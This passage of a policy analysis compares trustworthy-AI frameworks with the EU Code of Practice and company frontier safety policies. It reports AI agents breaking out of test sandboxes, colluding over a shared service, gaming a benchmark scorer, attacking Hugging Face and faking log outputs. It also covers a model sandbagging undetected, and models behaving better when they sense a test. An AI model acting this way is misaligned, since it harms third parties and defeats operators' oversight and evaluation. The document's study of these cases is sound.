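The Code best preserves accountability and security, and it covers both in far more detail than the expert group did. For instance, a manager responsible for monitoring systemic risk must not also run research or product development. External evaluators must be financially independent of the provider, but a provider can do without them if its model is about as safe as an earlier one or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator. ALLAI objects to both exceptions.

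The largest change is the shift from qualities a system should have to harms a provider should prevent. The HLEG wanted systems to be accessible to everyone. A model that answers English speakers well and Kyrgyz speakers badly falls short of that, but it probably poses no systemic risk. Many of the duties that moved elsewhere are now in the high-risk rules, which have been postponed, so the accuracy and oversight requirements the HLEG considered basic may not apply to the recruiter's chatbot until December 2027.

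### The dispute over fundamental rights

ALLAI argued during drafting that the Code underrepresented harm to fundamental rights. Earlier drafts separated "Selected" systemic risks from "Other" ones and treated rights as secondary. ALLAI is satisfied that the final text removed this distinction and made rights part of identifying systemic risk.

The final text only partly supports this. Providers must consider non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when they list possible risks, and must report certain breaches of fundamental rights within 15 days. But the four specified risks are the only ones they must analyse and set capability tiers for in every case. They have to analyse discrimination only if they first conclude that it is a systemic risk of their model. A provider could reason that small models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities,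 and analyse it no further. It would have to describe this process to the AI Office, which could object, but it would not have to test the model for bias.

The drafters' published statement does not discuss fundamental rights, but it calls the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Ordinary discrimination fits poorly with that reading. The chapter justifies its choice of four risks by citing their nature and sources and the international approaches mentioned in recital 110 of the Act.

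That recital is awkward for the drafters because it lists harmful bias and discrimination, as well as threats to privacy, among the risks that international approaches have identified. One could also argue that high capability contributes to the harm by extending a model's reach, even though the bias itself is not new. Employers may choose a model because it is the most capable, and if thousands of them do, a single bias can affect applicants across the EU.

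The drafters' reading is closer to the words "specific to" and keeps the chapter focused on dangers that few other rules address. But the recital makes it hard to argue that legislators meant to leave discrimination out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes the duties more broadly than the Code's list, naming threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. How much the difference matters will depend on whether the AI Office challenges a provider that leaves discrimination out of its analysis.

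ALLAI also objects to the influence providers had on the text. More than a thousand stakeholders contributed, but in the final stages the drafters held several closed-door workshops with providers. ALLAI thinks the result largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing under their own safety policies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and first used it within weeks, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers.

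Sources disagree about the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. A spokesman confirmed the requests the same day, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The 24th was a Monday, which fits both reports.

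The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

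By then the Commission also had specific incidents to ask about. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations during security tests. According to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public.

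On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

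Virkkunen's explanation points to a weakness in the reporting duty. She told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each deadline starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has longer to report. The Code does require providers to look for incidents, including in press and police reports, but the regulator has to judge whether they looked hard enough.

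Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely argument against coverage is that the agents escaped during tests, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 explicitly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code asks signatories to manage risk over the model's whole lifecycle. If the exemption applied, the office would have little power over an unreleased model that attacked another company, even though such an attack is one of the clearest cases of systemic risk so far.

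The August requests were "simple" ones. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a further one and then fine the company for not answering. It can also evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and restrict the model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is the same as for a high-risk provider that neglects its duties. Virkkunen called requests for information the usual first step and said investigations were possible.

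In November, several civil society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use these powers in full. According to Uuk, they also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on compute and test results. The request applies to nearly every step of the Code, from the estimate of training compute that brings a model under the rules to the test scores that determine its tier.

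## Capability thresholds in frontier safety policies

The risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice resemble the capability thresholds that AI developers had already set in their own frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company states in advance what it will do when its models reach certain levels of dangerous capability.

### The logic of a threshold

A property list joins its conditions with "and". A system is trustworthy if it is valid and safe and fair, and so on. A threshold policy consists of "if" statements: if a model's capability in a dangerous field reaches a stated level, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before work goes on. Let C be the model's capability in that field, T the threshold and S the required safeguards. The developer may proceed when

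C < T, or S is in place

and this has to be true for every field that the policy covers.

Suppose a developer's chatbot overlooks suitable female applicants, invents legal citations and cannot find unknown flaws in software. The next version treats applicants evenly and cites real cases, but it can break into a fully updated web browser.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Property list | Fails on fairness and validity | Passes on both |
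| Threshold policy | The developer may go ahead | The developer must first have safeguards against cyberattacks |

Under the threshold policy, the developer may release the old version, because a model too weak to be dangerous meets every condition automatically, however unreliable it is. Improving a model can also mean that the developer may no longer release it. The new version could reasonably be called unsafe in NIST's sense, in which case it fails the property list as well, but NIST does not specify how good at hacking a model must be to count as unsafe, or what the developer should do then.

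The remedies differ too. A developer has to fix unfairness by changing the model or how people use it, but when a model crosses a threshold, the developer can leave the capability alone and restrict who gets access to it.

### From Seoul to twelve policies

Anthropic published its first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2025) dates its first to that December. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They promised to define the level at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below that level.

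The commitments are voluntary. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Every policy METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds.

Three policies matter most here because the companies that wrote them build many of the leading models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares that version with the other companies' policies and the EU Code.

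### The parts of a policy

A policy starts from threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to a disaster. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three companies list different dangers.

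| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Threshold that also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Two thresholds | Thresholds |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Threshold | No threshold, but required safeguards in some cases | Exploratory approach |
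| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Threshold |

A threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do to reach it. OpenAI defines two levels. High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical capability opens an unprecedented new route. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with 2021 tools. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human involvement.

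The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with whatever else was on the market, a model only slightly better than a rival's dangerous one would never count as dangerous. For new weapons, Anthropic similarly uses a fixed comparison, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

To evaluate its models, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance, and can follow them with laboratory studies or expert attacks on the model. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of the company's thresholds. Anthropic takes a looser approach, writing that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong overall argument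 that the risk is contained.

The required safeguards depend on the threshold. OpenAI requires them before release for a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. The company plans separately for malicious users and misaligned models. It uses refusals, monitoring and customer vetting to limit misuse. For misalignment, it relies on oversight, restricted permissions and evidence that the model follows instructions.

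Finally, at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

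### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it placed Astra at that level in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first OpenAI model to be classified as Critical.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8,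 the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

The classification required OpenAI to show that its safeguards were sufficient. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran tests, modelled on the July break-in at Hugging Face, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*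 (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as harder to jailbreak than Sol, better at staying within its authority and less likely to take destructive actions. These are improvements in the kinds of properties that trustworthy AI frameworks list. Astra still needed stricter safeguards than any earlier OpenAI model because of what it could do if those properties failed.

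It is less clear whether OpenAI kept to its policy. For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 no such standard existed, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. By then it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and some evaluations of Astra under stricter controls, and part of the delay was a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

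OpenAI can argue that the halt applies only until it has specified the safeguards, and that it did so in August. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it means that the company wrote the standard in the same weeks it had to meet it. The threshold did place a burden on OpenAI, though. After 7 August the company monitored all use of Astra with tools, which it estimated took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

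### Claude Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

A second classification followed later in September, in the system card, the report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic found that the model had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones.

Under the current policy, a model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do work for which they would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the result could be at least as bad as COVID-19.

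At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), access rules for trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. The classifiers therefore apply to a customer who uses Opus 5.5 for biology, even though the model has stayed below the higher threshold.

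Showing that a model has not reached CB-2 is harder than showing that it has reached CB-1. Researchers can recruit beginners and measure whether a model helps them, as they did in the 2025 laboratory trial. They cannot easily recruit two groups of world-class weapons specialists, and a realistic test of designing a new pathogen would itself be dangerous. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 therefore depends more on indirect evidence and expert judgement.

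Whether a model reaches CB-2 also has a limited effect on Anthropic's own commitments. Had Opus 5.5 reached it, Anthropic would have extended protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and shared warning signs with policymakers. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends much more demanding measures, with security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

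### Thresholds that developers set and test themselves

The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", and that nobody outside can tell whether it matches another company's level. For automated AI research, it does not match Anthropic's. AI meets Anthropic's threshold if, among other conditions, it plausibly doubles the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires, on one of its two measures, that a new generation of models arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks instead of 20. If it took eight weeks, progress would be two and a half times as fast, which could meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's measure.

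The required safeguards are vague as well. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could allow a one in a hundred chance of disaster or one in a million.

In the companies' defence, they know their models best, and OpenAI published a classification that delayed its own product. Both also provide for outside checks under certain conditions. OpenAI brings in independent testers when it thinks deeper testing is warranted and suitable testers are available. Anthropic requires an outside review of a regular risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers models that have crossed its automated research threshold and the public version omits important information.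 A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. None of these checks gives outsiders the power to move a threshold or stop a release.

A threshold also works only if the tests detect the capability. If a model succeeds at a difficult attack in 10% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt per task will measure a 10% success rate. But an attacker who can try 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), if the attempts are independent. Anthropic (2026) reports that, in the first year of its policy, some of its evaluations lacked repeated sampling and others did not let the model reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

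A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so in adversarial tests, the company's monitors did not detect it. OpenAI stresses that these tests pushed the model to evade detection, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the result gives developers less reason to trust a low score if they rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch deliberate underperformance.

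The best way to handle imperfect tests is to act before they are conclusive. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it decided that it had. Similarly, Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

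Acting early does not help if the threshold is set at the wrong level. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached the Critical level, so models below that threshold did the damage. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployments, and did not monitor all training and testing in which models used tools.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

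Companies can also change their thresholds or what follows from them. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the existing thresholds or the required safeguards were in place (the simple rule "C < T, or S is in place").

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay only models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, until it can make a strong argument that they are safe. The promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk. If it applies because Anthropic is ahead, it lapses once Anthropic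 believes it has lost its lead.

Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is plausible for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals, but any developer can claim to be, and if all of them do, none has to stop.

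OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. But it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other company. As written, these conditions are stricter than Anthropic's.

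In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its public models and explains why it considers the benefits worth the risks. It also publishes safety goals and grades itself against them. These measures help outsiders, who could previously learn whether a model had crossed a capability threshold but less about the total risk. By themselves, however, they do not stop a company from running a large risk and reporting it honestly.

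A company may hold back a model even when no written commitment requires it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI reported that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and that models must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to release. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider a pause in cases its commitments do not cover. Such decisions depend on the judgement of the people in charge at the time, which the original policies were supposed to constrain.

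### Privacy, bias and persuasion

Even a perfectly enforced threshold policy would leave out most of the properties listed in trustworthy AI frameworks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for privacy, bias or everyday reliability. A company could comply fully and still sell the recruiter a chatbot that overlooks suitable women and invents qualifications, because the thresholds concern dangers such as helping someone build a weapon.

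The companies do not claim that their threshold policies cover every part of trustworthiness. Anthropic describes its policy as one part of its approach to safety and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI sets a high bar for the risks its policy covers, so that the gravest get attention in proportion to their size. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody addresses the remaining risks. A company that cites its threshold policy as proof that its model is trustworthy overstates what the policy covers.

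Persuasion is a harder case because OpenAI's framework once covered it. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still forbids political manipulation in its product rules. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that AI models can be more persuasive than champion debaters, but their experiments measured shifts in opinion, not harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. Harm that builds up over many conversations is easy to exclude from a framework designed for sudden disasters, even if the total is large.

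### The EU Code and state laws

METR (2025) wrote a sample policy that shows how the EU's Code of Practice combines these approaches. It is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but also on the elements common to company policies. OpenAI's framework begins with a short list of tracked dangers, while in METR's sample the developer identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable.

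Thresholds belong to the last of these steps. Some of the older properties, such as privacy and freedom from bias, enter at the first step, when the developer lists possible risks. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Campos, the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, says that his group had earlier tried to combine frontier AI practice with conventional risk management, and that the Code has largely improved on that attempt.

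Some US states have begun to turn these policies into legal duties. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they use thresholds to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The California law lets companies set the thresholds, so the objection that they assess themselves still applies. But they can be penalized for not following their frameworks, and if they change one significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

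The legal definition of a catastrophe is also much broader than OpenAI's. In California, a risk counts if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic and OpenAI both address such definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models above legal compute thresholds, which the company's own framework does not rely on. OpenAI says it wrote the document to meet both the Californian law and the EU Code. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a year earlier.

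## Whether trustworthiness can express misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment and loss of control concern what a model does without being asked and whether people can still stop it, whereas capability thresholds mostly concern what it can do. Neither term appears on the European or American list of trustworthiness properties, though one of the listed properties might cover them under another name.

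### Misalignment and error, loss of control and insecurity

Suppose the recruiter replaces her chatbot with an agent that can read email, edit the firm's records and make small payments. She asks it for a shortlist of 20 applicants by Friday, each with two references. If the agent misreads a CV and leaves out a qualified accountant, it has made an error. If the referees don't reply and the agent writes the references itself so that the shortlist passes the firm's checks, it is misaligned, because it has met the target in a way the recruiter would have forbidden.

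A more capable agent will misread fewer CVs, but it could also forge more convincing references. Broad definitions of misalignment do not distinguish between these failures, because they include any behaviour that developers did not intend. They even include a chatbot that overlooks suitable women, which trustworthiness lists already cover under fairness. The difficult cases are those in which a competent model does something its developers did not intend, such as forging a reference.

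Loss of control differs from insecurity in a similar way. A thief who copies the agent's files has breached its security, but the copy may still follow the thief's instructions. The recruiter can lose control of the agent even when every password is safe, for example if it keeps paying a reference agency after she has told it to stop.

In October 2026 the US government gave this distinction official wording. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which defines an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI). In such an incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the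 task or ensure human oversight.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an applicant hides a command in a CV and the agent obeys it, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed. They distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target. The same event can be both. A control incident can also happen outside computing, such as when an agent moves machinery or spends money without permission. The forged references and the unwanted payments would probably count as control incidents if they were significant enough, but the misread CV would not.

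The definition describes what an agent did, without considering its motives. This is sensible, because investigators can often establish from logs what an agent's instructions were but may never establish why it ignored them. However, an agent that misunderstood its limits can then fall under the same heading as one that worked around them. People can also lose control slowly, by handing over one decision after another until they can't take them back. The definition misses this because every step follows an instruction. Even so, National Law Review expects the term to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

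### The Hugging Face incident

The hardest real case so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began while the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and had no permission to contact the others. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other there and make the service send requests to the internet for them.

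*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on every task. However, they had read the published paper on the test and concluded that the automatic scorer might reject flags obtained this way. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

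The agents also kept working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these tasks, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident.

Some agents' written reasoning shows that the attack was not a simple misunderstanding. One agent described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part and left the board.

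The agents exploited real security flaws at both companies, and OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) gave a milder reading, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI also said that its models had not acted with malicious intent. Both statements may be true, but an AI system can be misaligned without malice.

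It is less clear that people lost control. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert, and the agents did not prevent them. The attack had not been stopped in the preceding days because nobody responsible had noticed it, although one internal team had seen an agent use a message board in late May. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control. An investigator from the METR and Redwood team, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last warning. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that experts saw in the event the risks of losing control of advanced AI and of models being used for cyberattacks.

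Under the October definition, the attack was clearly a control incident, because the agents broke out of the isolation their operator had imposed and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. For Hugging Face, it was also a cybersecurity incident. The agent that acted on the "GO" was instructed by another agent, but the definition covers "one or more" agents, so it makes sense to treat the group as a single source.

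The independent evidence has limits. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and agreed the scope with the investigators, who did not assess the company's safeguards or confirm the claims in its own report.

### The listed properties and the incident

An assessor could have recorded part of what happened under nearly every property on the two lists.

| Property | What an assessor could record | What it leaves out |
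|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The agents did not solve the tasks in the intended way | They were highly competent at what they did instead |
| Safe | Harm to another company's property | The unsanctioned messages in May, which harmed nobody outside |
| Secure and resilient | Flaws in the package service and at Hugging Face | The attacker was the system under test |
| Accountable and transparent | OpenAI published a report and answered for the incident | Agents had tried to falsify the records |
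| Explainable and interpretable | Reasoning that mentioned unauthorised access | Whether reasoning without such remarks would be reassuring |
| Privacy | Stolen credentials and private data | Why the agents took them |
| Fairness | Nothing | The whole incident |
| Societal well-being | A risk to services that many people use | The conduct that caused it |
| Human agency and oversight | Nobody directed the agents or stopped them in time | Whether the agents would have accepted correction |

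Validity could cover more than the table suggests. One could reasonably say that an agent's intended use includes an unspoken requirement not to break into other companies, so an agent that does so isn't valid. But a tester would then have to list everything the operator would object to, which nobody can do for an agent with open-ended tasks. The word "implicit" in an official definition would raise the same difficulty, though after an event, when an investigator has only one action to judge.

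Safety can express more of the problem. A break-in damages property, and an agent that can escape from its sandbox is unsafe in the everyday sense. But safety concerns outcomes, and an assessor who looks only at outcomes will learn of misalignment only after it has done harm. The forged references would not cause any of the harms that NIST's definition of safety covers.

Transparency depends on accurate records. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked, for instance by pretending to run one command while running another. The examples were trials that were easy to notice, and agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, an auditor can't rely much on a log that the agent can alter.

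Of the requirements for trustworthy AI, human agency and oversight comes closest to describing loss of control. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes the guidelines as requiring AI systems to "allow for human oversight", and the European Commission's summary adds that systems should not limit or misguide human autonomy. The underlying principle of autonomy goes further. The AI HLEG's 2018 draft defined it as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", and loss of control would take away that freedom on a large scale.

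The requirement mostly applies to the people who design and run a system, who have to provide a stop button, a reviewer or a dashboard. OpenAI had ways to stop its agents, and it had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running those monitors on these tests. The requirement covers that mistake, but it is much less useful for judging whether the agent will interfere with the stop button. The EU's Code of Practice may be clearer on this because it lists loss of control as a separate risk.

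### The longer-term concerns of 2018 and 2019

The expert group did discuss AI that might act on its own. The first chapter of its December 2018 draft, on ethical purpose, listed critical concerns. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) notes that the group reached no consensus on these concerns and asked the public for comments. The longer-term concerns were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence that repeatedly improves itself without supervision.

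The final text of April 2019 moved the concerns to a section after the three main chapters, separate from the seven requirements. The passage on the longer term described AI as still limited to particular domains and reliant on engineers to specify its targets precisely. It recommended reassessing the subject regularly because the possible effects were large and the developments uncertain. A footnote gave the examples and added that many people considered them unrealistic. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in a Berlin newspaper at the time that the guidelines ignored long-term risks.

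Neither version turned the concerns into a requirement. That was defensible in 2019, when few systems could act for long without supervision, and the group did ask for the subject to be kept under review. The assumption about precise targets, which resembles the assumption of an intended purpose, has held up less well. In ExploitGym, the target was precise (retrieve the flag), and the trouble came from actions that the target did not rule out.

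### When a model behaves differently under test

Legislators could add an entry on misalignment to either list. A more serious objection is that an assessor could not establish whether a model satisfied it:

- Assessors verify a listed property by testing the system and assuming that it will behave the same way in use.
- A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.
- For such a model, good test results are weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

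Ordinary errors do not depend on whether anyone is testing. The CV classifier misses 20% of suitable applicants during the test, and it will miss about 20% of similar applicants afterwards. The HLEG guidelines rely on this when they call for more extensive testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight, because these measures help only if the tests are informative.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models misbehave in use, and well-behaved models always pass the test. If the tests catch 90% of the misbehaving models, 10 of them pass, along with the 900 good ones. The chance that a model with a clean result misbehaves is then 10 ÷ 910, or 1.1%. If the tests catch only 20%, 80 misbehaving models pass, and the chance is 80 ÷ 980, or 8.2%. In general,

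chance of misbehaviour after a clean test = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the share of models that misbehave and d is the share of those that the tests catch. An assessor who began at 10% and ends at 8.2% has learned very little.

Repeating the tests may not help. If five independent tests each caught 20% of the misbehaving models, only about 33 of the 100 would pass all five, and the chance that a passing model is misbehaving would fall to 3.5%. But if the 80 models that pass the first test do so because they recognise tests, they will pass the next four as well, and the chance will stay at 8.2%. Failing a test is still strong evidence of misbehaviour, as long as well-behaved models rarely fail.

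A system does not need intentions to behave well only when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that engineers had deliberately written to recognise emissions tests and switch on the full pollution controls only during them. A language model could acquire a similar habit without anyone planning it, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

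In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. After they trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against such conduct, its rate of covert actions across 26 tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being tested and more if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

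Anthropic reported similar findings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that month. The model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activations associated with test-like situations, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. In early 2026, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, that model so often remarked on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

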